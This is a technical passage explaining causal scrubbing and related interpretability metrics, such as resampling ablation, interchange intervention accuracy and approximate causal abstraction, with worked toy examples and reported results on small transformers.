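$$(p \to q) \text{ in } I \ \Rightarrow\ (c(p) \to c(q)) \text{ in } G$$

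If $D'$ depends on $A'$, for example, then $A$ must feed into $D$, since otherwise $A$'s value couldn't reach $D$. But an edge in $G$ doesn't need a counterpart in $I$. $G$ has an edge from $z_2$ to $A$, while $I$ has none from $z_2$ to $A'$, and leaving it out amounts to claiming that $A$ makes no important use of $z_2$.

The hypothesis corresponds to the subgraph made up of the nodes of $G$ that $c$ maps to and the edges that match edges of $I$. This subgraph has the same shape as $I$. Since $c$ also matches input to input and output to output, the subgraph consists of paths from the network's input to its output.

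A hypothesis can be about paths alone. An earlier draft of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives an example for a small language model, in which $I$ is a copy of $G$ with one edge missing. The hypothesis is only that this edge is unimportant, and no features are specified.

### Rewriting the graph

A trained network is rarely divided into nodes that suit the hypothesis. A correspondence pairs one node with one node, whereas a cell in an alignment map can contain several neurons. A researcher who thinks four neurons hold one variable must therefore first merge them into one node. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* allows any rewrite of $G$ that gives the same output on every input.

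A common way to rewrite the graph is to duplicate a node. Suppose a head $h$ reads from $p$ and $q$ and feeds into $u$ and $v$, and the researcher thinks that $u$ uses only the information from $p$ while $v$ uses only the information from $q$. With a single node for $h$, the interpretation graph needs all four edges, so it also allows paths from $p$ to $v$ and from $q$ to $u$. With two identical copies of $h$, one feeding $u$ and the other feeding $v$, the researcher can mark only $p$ as important for the first copy and only $q$ for the second.

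To make a claim about a subspace, the researcher splits an activation vector into a projection and a remainder:

$$h = QQ^{\top}h + (h - QQ^{\top}h)$$

Here $Q$ holds the directions of the subspace, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). Each term becomes a node, and the correspondence maps the variable only to the first, the projection onto the subspace. Scrubbing then takes the projection from an input with the same value of the variable and the remainder from a random input. A DAS swap leaves the remainder at its base value, so it doesn't test whether the model needs the information in the remainder.

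A third rewrite tests a formula $\varphi$ that predicts an activation $a$:

$$a(x) = \varphi(x) + (a(x) - \varphi(x))$$

The hypothesis marks the estimate as important and the error as unimportant. If the formula is poor, the error contains information that the network's performance depends on, and resampling it raises the loss. Redwood Research used this method on a model that checks whether brackets balance, with a formula that turns the proportion of opening brackets into a predicted activation. The formula specifies an encoding from the feature to the activation, which is the opposite direction to a value map. The rewrite suits continuous quantities, for which two inputs rarely have exactly the same value, so the estimate mostly stays the same and the test depends on the error.

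The appendix handles neurons that mix several features in a similar way. For example, a unit that squares a mixture of two features computes

$$(cx_1 + dx_2)^2 = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2$$

where $c$ and $d$ are weights. The first two terms each concern one feature, and the last is interference between them. The researcher leaves the interference term unexplained and resamples it. If the network compensates for the interference elsewhere, resampling breaks the compensation and the loss changes.

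A rewrite only has to preserve the graph's outputs, which is a weak constraint. A rotation keeps every activation recoverable, but other rewrites can discard them all. If a model is always right and its loss is always zero, the researcher may replace the whole graph with the constant zero, which explains the loss perfectly but reveals nothing about the network. The appendix acknowledges such trivial rewrites and leaves it to the researcher to avoid them.

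### Which activations can be swapped?

The hypothesis permits a swap at a node of $G$ if the matching node of $I$ has the same value on both inputs. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true".

| Node | Value in $I$ on (5, 6, 7) | Value in $I$ on (8, 0, 4) | May we swap it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 5 > 3: true | 8 > 3: true | Yes |
| $B$ | 6 > 3: true | 0 > 3: false | No |
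| $C$ | None | None | Yes, with any input |
| $D$ | True | True | Yes |

We can also change the unimportant inputs to a node. $A$ should depend only on $z_1$, so the $z_2$ and $z_3$ that it receives can come from any example in the dataset. The same is true of the $z_1$ and $z_3$ that $B$ receives. We make these replacements separately for each node, so $A$ and $B$ can receive different values of $z_2$ in the same run.

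Redwood Research illustrates this by "treeifying" $G$, or drawing it as a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. Swapping the activation of $A$ is then the same as changing all the copies of the input that lead into $A$.

### The algorithm, step by step

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, choosing new inputs at random as it goes. Here is one possible run:

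1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The output node has two important parents, $D$ and the label.
2. $D'$ is true on the reference input, so draw another input on which it is true, say (8, 0, 4). This becomes the reference for $D$. For the label, draw an input with the same label, which gives "true" again.
3. On (8, 0, 4), $A'$ is true and $B'$ is false. Draw an input for $A$ whose first number is above 3, say (9, 1, 2), and one for $B$ whose second number isn't, say (2, 3, 6). $C$ is unimportant, so record its activation on any random input, say (1, 7, 5).
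4. Only the first number matters to $A$, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input, say (4, 8, 0). $A$ therefore runs on (9, 8, 0).
5. Only the second number matters to $B$, so keep the 3 and take the others from another random input, say (7, 2, 1). $B$ runs on (7, 3, 1).
6. Compute $D$ from these three activations, then compute the loss using the label "true".

All three original numbers have been replaced. $B'$ has changed from true to false, although the table rules out swapping $B$ on its own. The change is allowed because the algorithm first replaced the reference input for the whole of $D$, and $D'$ is true on both inputs. If the hypothesis is right, $D$ should still have the same effect on the loss. The algorithm repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with that of the untouched network.

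In step 3, $A'$ and $B'$ both take their values from (8, 0, 4), so $D'$ receives a combination of values that a real input produces. The appendix proves that every node of $I$ receives each combination exactly as often as it would in ordinary runs. Within that constraint, the mixture of inputs is as random as possible (maximum entropy).

This makes scrubbing more demanding than most tests of circuits, which alter only activations outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes scrubbing as resampling activations both inside and outside the circuit. For example, if a node inside the circuit is supposed to detect even numbers, scrubbing can replace its activation on one even input with its activation on any other even input.

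The tree also makes the method require a lot of computation. The small example above combines up to six inputs in one run, and one hypothesis about the bracket model combines up to 51. In a graph that branches repeatedly, the number of paths grows exponentially, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls the method impractical for hypotheses of even moderate complexity. That paper's search algorithm, ACDC, avoids much of this computation by considering only which edges matter, without assigning features to nodes.

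### Why unimportant parents share an input

In step 4, $z_2$ and $z_3$ came from the same random input. Redwood Research requires all the unimportant parents of a node to share a random input because the result would otherwise depend on how the researcher drew the graph. A layer of GPT-2 small can appear as a single node or as 12 separate heads. If every unimportant node had its own random input, splitting the layer into heads would introduce 12 random inputs instead of one.

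Whether unimportant values are computed from one shared random input or from separate ones can change whether a hypothesis passes. Suppose a node computes $p + r + s$, where $p$ is important and $s$ is always equal to $-r$. With a shared random input, $r$ and $s$ still cancel, and the hypothesis that they are unimportant passes. With separate inputs, $r$ might be 4 and $s$ might be −1, which adds 3 to the result. A shared input tests whether $r$ and $s$ together carry anything useful about the current input. Separate inputs also test the hypothesis that the relationship between them doesn't matter, which is more specific because it permits more swaps.

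Unimportant parents of different nodes get separate inputs by default, as $A$ and $B$ did in the run above. According to the appendix, it is also reasonable to use a single random input for all the unimportant nodes, or one for each, though these test slightly different claims. The appendix gives reasons against making separate inputs the general rule, including that the mixture should keep some of the correlations found in real data.

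A researcher can make the choice explicit by merging unimportant nodes that should share an input and adding a matching node to $I$ that has only one possible value. Because this node has the same value on every input, any input can supply the activation. Once every node and edge of $G$ has a counterpart in $I$, the correspondence is an isomorphism.

Geiger and colleagues restate causal scrubbing with a separate random input for each unmatched connection. Their version would reject the hypothesis about $r$ and $s$ that Redwood Research's version accepts.

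### The case for resampling

Researchers have often tested whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that neither method matches the claim researchers usually want to test. Calling a component unimportant more plausibly means that the network doesn't depend on which input produced the activation, though it may still need the activation to stay in its usual range. If the network never used the activation at all, replacing it with an enormous number would do no harm, but in practice that would badly damage the model's performance. Resampling tests the more plausible claim by replacing the activation with one from another input, which keeps it in its usual range but removes its connection to the current input.

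The appendix describes three faults in zero and mean ablation. The first is that they can insert activations the network never produces. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 at random and the next step squares it. The sign has no effect, so the component carries no information about the input. Replacing its output with the mean of 0 still changes the square from 1 to 0, while resampling leaves it at 1.

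The second fault is that mean ablation's effect on performance can be arbitrary. A model that predicts a number might happen to output larger values when a component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then make the component look useful on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and harmful on data where they are too low, even if the component is irrelevant in both cases.

Third, a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. A hypothetical example in the appendix is a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training. The model normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the model use M3, so M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 instead supplies an active signal from the wrong input, and performance drops.

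Researchers still use different kinds of ablation despite these arguments. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) freeze everything outside their circuits at its mean over the training data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but still uses zero ablation in its main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation.

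Resampling can also take the network outside its normal range, because real activations from different inputs can form a combination that no single real input produces. In the run above, $A$ received (9, 8, 0), which may not occur anywhere in the dataset.

### How scrubbing differs from interchange interventions

An interchange intervention changes the algorithm as well as the network. Suppose the base input is (5, 1, 7) and the source is (2, 6, 4). Giving $A'$ its value from the source makes it false, and since $B'$ is already false on the base input, $D'$ changes from true to false. The experimenter checks whether swapping $A$ changes the network's answer in the same way. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs give $A'$ different values. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to choose inputs and never intervenes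 on it.

The two methods can therefore catch the same mistake in different ways. In the earlier network for adding three numbers, an interchange intervention shows that $H_3$ is the wrong place for the intermediate sum, because swapping it doesn't change the output. Scrubbing swaps $H_3$ only between inputs with the same intermediate sum, so these swaps can't reveal the error. But scrubbing also treats $H_1$, the copy of the sum that the output uses, as unimportant, and replaces it with its value on a random input. If that input is (4, 5, 6), the output for (1, 2, 3) becomes 12 instead of staying at 6.

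Interchange interventions can also test combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose the first two numbers are equal in every input, so that $A'$ and $B'$ always agree. Replacing the "or" in the hypothesis with "and" doesn't change the value of $D'$ on any input, so both versions permit the same swaps and get the same score from scrubbing. An interchange intervention that makes $A'$ false while $B'$ stays true distinguishes them, because the "or" version predicts true and the "and" version predicts false.

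Causal scrubbing has no value map, so the correspondence specifies which nodes match but not which activation means "true". Scrubbing tests only whether inputs that give a node of $I$ the same value are interchangeable at the matching node of $G$. The permitted swaps would be the same whether $A$ is high or low when the first number is above 3. $A$ could also store the exact number, as long as the rest of the network treats all numbers above 3 alike and all other numbers alike.

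The scores also differ, because interchange intervention accuracy counts each swap separately, while scrubbing compares two averages, in which errors can cancel. If two inputs have losses of 0 and 1, and scrubbing changes them to 1 and 0, the average stays at 0.5. The appendix defends averages by arguing that comparing results input by input would force the researcher to explain noise, such as the particular outputs of an untrained network.

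The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest standard and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The earlier network with a stand-in neuron fits this ranking, since the claim that only the main neuron is important passes causal scrubbing but fails under interchange interventions.

The handmade network for hierarchical equality doesn't fit the ranking. Assigning $Y_1$ to $H_1$ through $H_4$ and leaving the neurons for the second pair unmapped passes every interchange intervention. But causal scrubbing treats unmapped neurons as irrelevant and resamples them, so the network compares the first pair with a second pair from some other input. To make the weaker claim about $Y_1$ alone, without implying that the other neurons don't matter, the researcher would first have to merge the neurons for the second pair into the output node.

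## Which hypotheses did causal scrubbing support, and which false ones does it accept?

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to two small transformers, one that checks whether parentheses balance and one trained on ordinary text. The tests supported the outline of the explanation proposed for each model but exposed gaps in the details. Later tests on artificial graphs, where the right answer was known in advance, showed that a false hypothesis can get a perfect score.

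### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss means little by itself, so Redwood Research places it on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the loss of the untouched network, which counts as 100 per cent. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs, which counts as zero. The result can be negative or above 100 per cent, so it isn't really a fraction.

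The zero point is a low baseline because a confident network scored against shuffled labels often assigns high probability to wrong answers, which gives a higher loss than a calibrated guess made with no information.

### The parenthesis checker

The first network has three layers with two heads each, and classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer, since the numbering starts at zero. Redwood Research tested three claims:

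1. Three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth is never negative.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the position of the first parenthesis. There, head 0.0 has written the proportion of opening parentheses in the whole sequence, and the token itself shows whether the sequence starts correctly.
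3. Head 2.1 reads every position. What matters at each one is whether the nesting depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| All three | 1.22 | 72% |

The scores fall because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, often several layers deep. Head 2.1 gets its whole activation from one replacement sequence under claim 1 alone, but under claim 3 it gets a separate replacement for every position, up to 42. A sign of imbalance in any one of these replacements can make the head signal "unbalanced". If each replacement had a 2 per cent chance of carrying such a sign by mistake, 40 of them would cause a false alarm 55 per cent of the time.

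Claim 1 alone scores well partly because it doesn't specify how the heads compute their checks. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that claim 1 alone is the better explanation.

The scale also makes these results look better than they are. About 26 per cent of the test sequences are balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87 per cent on this scale and well above the 72 per cent for all three claims. But the scrubbed network keeps some of the relevant information, since it still classifies 82 per cent of sequences correctly, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high largely because it still assigns high probabilities to wrong answers. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later regretted being too confident about what these percentages mean.

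### Induction heads

Redwood Research studied induction in the second network, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. In induction, a model continues a phrase from earlier in the text. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and the text now ends in "Mrs. Durs", the next token should be "ley".

An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each available token. It then copies a value from the tokens whose keys match best. The usual account of induction, which *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* calls naive, makes a claim about each part:

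- The query at the second "urs" comes only from that token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model.
- The key at "ley" comes only from a first-layer head that copies information from the previous token, "urs".
- The value at "ley" comes only from that token's own embedding.

The experimenters ran every other path into the induction heads on a different text. They also used a different zero point for the scale: the loss when the induction heads ran entirely on the other text, which was 0.213. The untouched model's loss was 0.160, so the scale covers a difference of 0.053. The naive hypothesis recovered 35 per cent of that difference.

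They then added pathways in three steps:

1. **Current and previous tokens.** The induction heads can also use what all the first-layer heads contribute from the current token and, for keys, from the previous one. The claim is that this typical contribution matters, while the way attention varies from text to text doesn't.
2. **Three consecutive tokens.** Queries and keys can use the current token and the two before it. This allows a stronger response when a longer stretch matches, such as "D" and "urs" together.
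3. **Repeated tokens.** Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The claim is that their contribution to the query is essentially what it would be if they attended only to the current token. Scrubbing resamples the difference.

The table shows the loss recovered, in per cent, when the experimenters scrubbed the inputs to each part separately and then all together.

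| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| After step 1 | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| After step 2 | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| After step 3 | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

In every row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three, so three claims that each look fairly accurate can combine into a poor explanation.

Leaving the previous-token head and the three repeated-token heads unscrubbed for queries and keys recovered 91 per cent. The experimenters preferred the 86 per cent hypothesis because it is more specific about what those heads do. Adding a rule for punctuation and other cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually raised its recovery to 89 per cent.

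These scores support only claims about pathways, because the hypotheses removed edges from the network's graph but assigned no features to its nodes. The scores also apply to text chosen because induction is often useful there, and they were lower when all tokens were included. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) continued this work by stating hypotheses as sets of important paths. When a hypothesis about induction heads failed, researchers used the paper's method to trace the discrepancy to particular paths and refine the hypothesis.

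Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. In the original work, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one when everything outside the circuit was set to its mean. With scrubbing, it kept 50 per cent when every path could pass through MLPs, and 22 per cent when only direct interactions between the circuit's heads were allowed. Variengien says the results differ because resampling does more damage here than mean ablation, and because scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the earlier test let every head in the circuit receive the correct outputs of all the others. Variengien still thinks the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the task, but concludes that many more paths matter.

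### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the complete algorithm of a trained network, so these studies can't show how often scrubbing gives the wrong result. Scheurer and colleagues therefore built small computational graphs by hand and tested true and false hypotheses about them in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023).

Causal scrubbing ranked the hypotheses sensibly on one graph, which adds four digits in a fixed order. There was one hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of zero, and so did the order that swapped the first two digits, since their sum is the same either way. The other orders had higher losses, which grew as more of the intermediate sums were wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

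Causal scrubbing accepted a false hypothesis about a graph that was bad at its task. The task was XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The graph returned the first bit, so it was right half the time. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second bit. Scrubbing therefore kept the second bit and replaced the first at random, which made the graph's answer random. That answer was also right half the time, so the average loss didn't change. Shuffling the labels gives the same loss too, so the formula for loss recovered becomes zero divided by zero, and "fully recovered" means only that the scrubbed loss matched the original.

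Their second example does better than chance. The task is to add a list of numbers in which the last is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The graph adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing can replace it.

For example, the correct answer for (3, 5, 2, −1) is 9, but the graph outputs 11. If scrubbing replaces −1 with +1, the output rises to 13 and the error to 4. For (3, 5, 2, +1), the correct answer is 11. Replacing +1 with −1 lowers the output from 13 to 11, which happens to be correct.

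| Real last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| +1 or −1 | The same number | 50% | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(4) = 2$$

The false hypothesis therefore recovers 100 per cent of the loss, on a scale where shuffled labels give an error of 6. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, and it depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6, which would expose the problem.

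Cancellation also requires a network that makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve perfect answers. The parenthesis checker's original loss was only 0.0003, so scrubbing could hardly lower it. The language model's loss could fall further.

### Other ways for a false hypothesis to pass

A hypothesis can even score above 100 per cent by supplying information that the network lacks. In an example from Redwood Research's appendix, a model is asked for a bit that it can't compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" for 0 points. It averages 0.25 points over both modes.

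The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard case whose answer is 1, scrubbing can then insert the model's output from any easy case where it guessed 1. If the model guesses 0 and 1 equally often, half of the hard cases receive the correct answer, and the average score rises to 2.625.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis when features are correlated. It can't separate two features that always agree in the dataset, and confusing two that usually agree may lower the score only slightly. In the parenthesis study, an early version of claim 1 left out the check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. It recovered 88 per cent, and adding the check raised this to 93. Only sequences such as ")(()", with equal counts but the wrong start, distinguish the two versions. The omission was not clear from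 the 88 per cent score, and claims 1 and 2 together got the same score with the right feature.

A coarse node can hide the algorithm the network uses. If a single node of the interpretation graph stands for "sort the list", quicksort and merge sort both pass, just as both fit the simplified model of bubble sort described earlier. A hypothesis that divides quicksort into several nodes is easier to refute, and scrubbing should reject it if the network uses merge sort. Two procedures that agree on the test data may still disagree on other inputs. For positive numbers, "is the first number larger?" and "is its square larger?" always have the same answer, but for −3 and 2 they don't.

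Redwood Research also describes errors from leaving out inhibitory circuits, which suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it would give the wrong answer. On data where the rule always works, these circuits only hurt performance. Suppose one component adds 6 to the right answer's score, another adds 3, and an inhibitor subtracts 3. The full network's score is 6, and a hypothesis that includes only the first component also predicts 6. If resampling the other two removes their average effect, the hypothesis passes even though it omits two of the three components that affect the score.

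Scrubbing can also reduce noise by breaking a correlation. If two terms always carry the same error, with variance 1, the error in their sum has variance 4. Drawing the terms from separate inputs reduces this to 2. In one version of claim 3, splitting each position's activation into terms from different sequences raised the loss recovered from 77 to 84 per cent. Redwood Research didn't accept this as a real improvement, because the more specific hypothesis also permits drawing the terms together, which brings the score back down.

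### Possible remedies

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each example. In the sum task, errors of 0 and 4 would stand out against a constant error of 2. Redwood Research had begun doing this too, although it said it used averages to avoid having to explain noise. A commenter on their post objected that a circuit with no net effect on one dataset may matter a lot on another, so researchers would want to know about it.

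Comparing outputs directly still wouldn't catch everything. One of the replies to Redwood Research's appendix gives the example of a network that computes

$$f(x) = \sin x + \sin x - \sin x$$

with three separate components. A hypothesis with only one of them reproduces every output exactly but misses the other two.

Redwood Research's own proposal is to have a second person, the adversary, try to change the hypothesis's score by adding details to it. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the mode matters. Hard cases could then be swapped only with other hard cases, and the average would fall from 2.625 back to 0.25.

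This kind of addition doesn't help with the sum task. No matter how the adversary restricts the swaps, scrubbing replaces −1 with +1 as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. An adversary who can choose the worst permitted swap can expose the false hypothesis, because always inserting +1 gives errors of 2 and 4, which average 3. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that this test isn't equivalent to combining hypotheses.

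The adversarial approach may also require the adversary to rewrite the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and Redwood Research doesn't know how to combine the rewritten graph with that hypothesis. It suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation.

Another response, from Shlegeris, is that passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis. Scrubbing tests one demanding prediction of a hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps together won't change the average result, and false hypotheses sometimes make true predictions. A clear failure is stronger evidence, because a completely correct hypothesis shouldn't fail.

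### What became of the method

Shlegeris later judged the work's main contribution to be negative results about interpretability. Shlegeris thought it showed that induction heads were more complicated than many people had claimed, and that it helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable one available. The suggested reasons for its limited use were that it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, "because they actually are unimpressive".

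A co-author agreed with much of this but pointed out that researchers had used the method with reasonable success on very small models. The co-author's tests had largely supported an existing explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic, and other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges.

Since then, researchers seem to have adopted the resampling step more widely than the full procedure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

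## What does a score below 100 per cent show?

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and one failed swap among the 6,561 for an equality variable refutes it. Trained networks often fail by that standard, so researchers report a score instead. They must then decide whether 70 or 90 per cent is close enough to say that the network carries out the algorithm, and the answer depends on how they built the score.

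### Distance, distribution and statistic

Geiger and colleagues relax the equation for constructive abstraction into a graded measure called approximate abstraction. Instead of requiring the two sides of the equation to be equal, it measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

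The researcher chooses Sim, $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{S}$. Sim measures the distance (or similarity) between two states of the algorithm. $\mathbb{P}$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic, such as the mean, that reduces all the comparisons to one number.

Their example is a detailed model that adds two whole numbers and a coarse model that adds only multiples of 10. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 12 + 25, rounding the sum gives 30, and so does adding 10 and 20. For 17 + 25, rounding the sum gives 40, but adding 10 and 20 gives 30. The coarse model's answer is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. That happens for 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so if all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

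Other statistics give very different numbers for the same two models:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean error | 4.5 |
| Median error | 0 |
| Largest error | 10 |
| Share of sums that are wrong | 45% |
| Mean error for the worst first number (one ending in 9) | 9 |

The distribution matters even more. If every number ends in a digit from 0 to 4, there is never a carry and the error is always 0. If every number ends in a digit from 5 to 9, the error is always 10.

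In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) judge a coarse model by its worst-case error. The model is an approximate abstraction to within $\alpha$ if no permitted intervention, on any input, produces an error larger than $\alpha$. For the rounded sum, the smallest such $\alpha$ is 10. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the exact definition.

A worst case gives a guarantee, which a mean doesn't, but it can depend entirely on situations nobody cares about. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing, but someone who sets the room to 70°F doesn't have that in mind. Beckers and colleagues therefore add versions of the error measure that average over inputs, and over the different ways of carrying out an intervention, weighted by how likely each is. Another version measures only how often the error reaches a chosen size. All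 of these still take the worst case over interventions, as in the last row of the table. Beckers and colleagues don't specify how to measure distance, because one researcher may care about predictions of height and another about predictions of gender.

Whether a neural network shows any error can depend on the choice of distribution. The handmade network for hierarchical equality, for example, matches its algorithm perfectly on interchange interventions but not on some settings that no input produces.

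### The formula for interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one special case of this measure:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Here "out" keeps the output and discards every other variable, and the large brackets equal 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The statistic is the mean, written $\mathbb{E}$, and the distribution covers whichever interchange interventions the researcher decides to run. A worst-case statistic would be pointless, because a single failure would make the score 0. Since the outputs are compared before averaging, errors can't cancel out as they can in loss recovered, the score used in causal scrubbing.

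If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is just the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Many swaps between different inputs should also leave the output unchanged, and these set a minimum for the score.

Suppose the network gets every base input right, and half of the planned swaps should leave its output as it was. An alignment map that picks out a dead neuron, one that never affects anything, then scores 50 per cent. In general, if a share $u$ of the swaps should leave the output unchanged,

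$$\mathrm{IIA} = u \cdot r_{\text{same}} + (1-u) \cdot r_{\text{change}}$$

where $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{change}}$ are the success rates on the two kinds of swap. With $u$ at 50 per cent and $r_{\text{same}}$ at 100, an overall score of 90 per cent means that only 80 per cent of the swaps that should change the output did so correctly.

The baseline score is often above 50 per cent. With three shapes, a random pair matches a third of the time, so $Y_1$ has the same value on the base and the source in $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 5/9$ of cases. Swapping a dead neuron leaves the network's answer unchanged, so it passes 3,645 of the 6,561 swaps, or 56 per cent. Copying the network's entire state from the source also scores 56 per cent. This gives the source's answer, which is correct whenever the second pairs of the two inputs are both equal or both unequal.

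In the earlier network for Boolean conjunction, the wrong alignment passed 15 of 16 swaps. Twelve of those 16 should have left the output unchanged, so a dead neuron would have scored 75 per cent. The wrong alignment passed three of the four swaps that should have changed the output.

Floors are much lower when there are many possible answers. For questions like "what month is six months after August?", swapping in a random starting month should leave the answer unchanged only one time in 12, so a score of 70 per cent would be strong evidence there but weak evidence on a yes-or-no task. Even after subtracting the floor, it is more informative to report the success rates on the two kinds of swap separately, because rates of 100 and 80 per cent give the same total as 80 and 100. The first pattern suggests a cell that is too small, and the second a cell that is too large.

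### Failures that single swaps miss

A perfect score for each variable doesn't guarantee a match either. Take an algorithm that copies a number $X$ into $A$, copies $A$ into $B$ and outputs $B$. Suppose the network instead makes two separate copies of its input, and then computes

$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad O = a + b - x$$

The network outputs $x$ on every ordinary run. With 3 as the base input, swaps from the sources 7 and 5 give:

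| Swap | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ from 7 | $B$ = 7, output 7 | $b$ = 3, output 7 |
| $B$ from 5 | Output 5 | Output 5 |
| $A$ from 7 and $B$ from 5 | Output 5 | Output 9 |

Every swap of one variable gives the right output, so both variables have an IIA of 100 per cent. But the first row already violates constructive abstraction, since changing $a$ should have changed $b$. This doesn't lower IIA, which compares only outputs. The last row does change the output, but a researcher will see this only by swapping both variables at once. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any set of variables because two models may differ only when several variables change together.

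In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) measured how much such omissions matter. They tested over thirty metrics on simulated systems with known explanations, including gases, logic circuits and a microprocessor. They also built six small cases, each pairing a valid explanation with a subtly broken version. IIA distinguished between the two versions in two of the six cases.

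Their own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six cases. It averages the mismatch over high-level variables, not just the output, often sets several variables at once, and adds random disturbances to the unmapped variables. Without those disturbances, it missed two of the six. However, any effect the disturbances have counts as an error. The second hidden layer of the handmade network is unmapped but carries the signal to the output, so a researcher would have to exempt it from the disturbances.

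Random swaps can also miss rare failures. If a hypothesis is wrong on 1 per cent of swaps, 30 random swaps will all succeed 74 per cent of the time. Méloux and colleagues tested how many interventions it takes to detect a false hypothesis, using transformers that a compiler had built to rank the tokens in a list. Their false hypothesis was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which is less common in longer lists. The number of interventions they needed rose in proportion to the length of the list, so it depended on how rare the error was and not on the size of the network. For the separate problem of sampling error, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluations that remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops testing.

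### Noise, or a different algorithm on some inputs?

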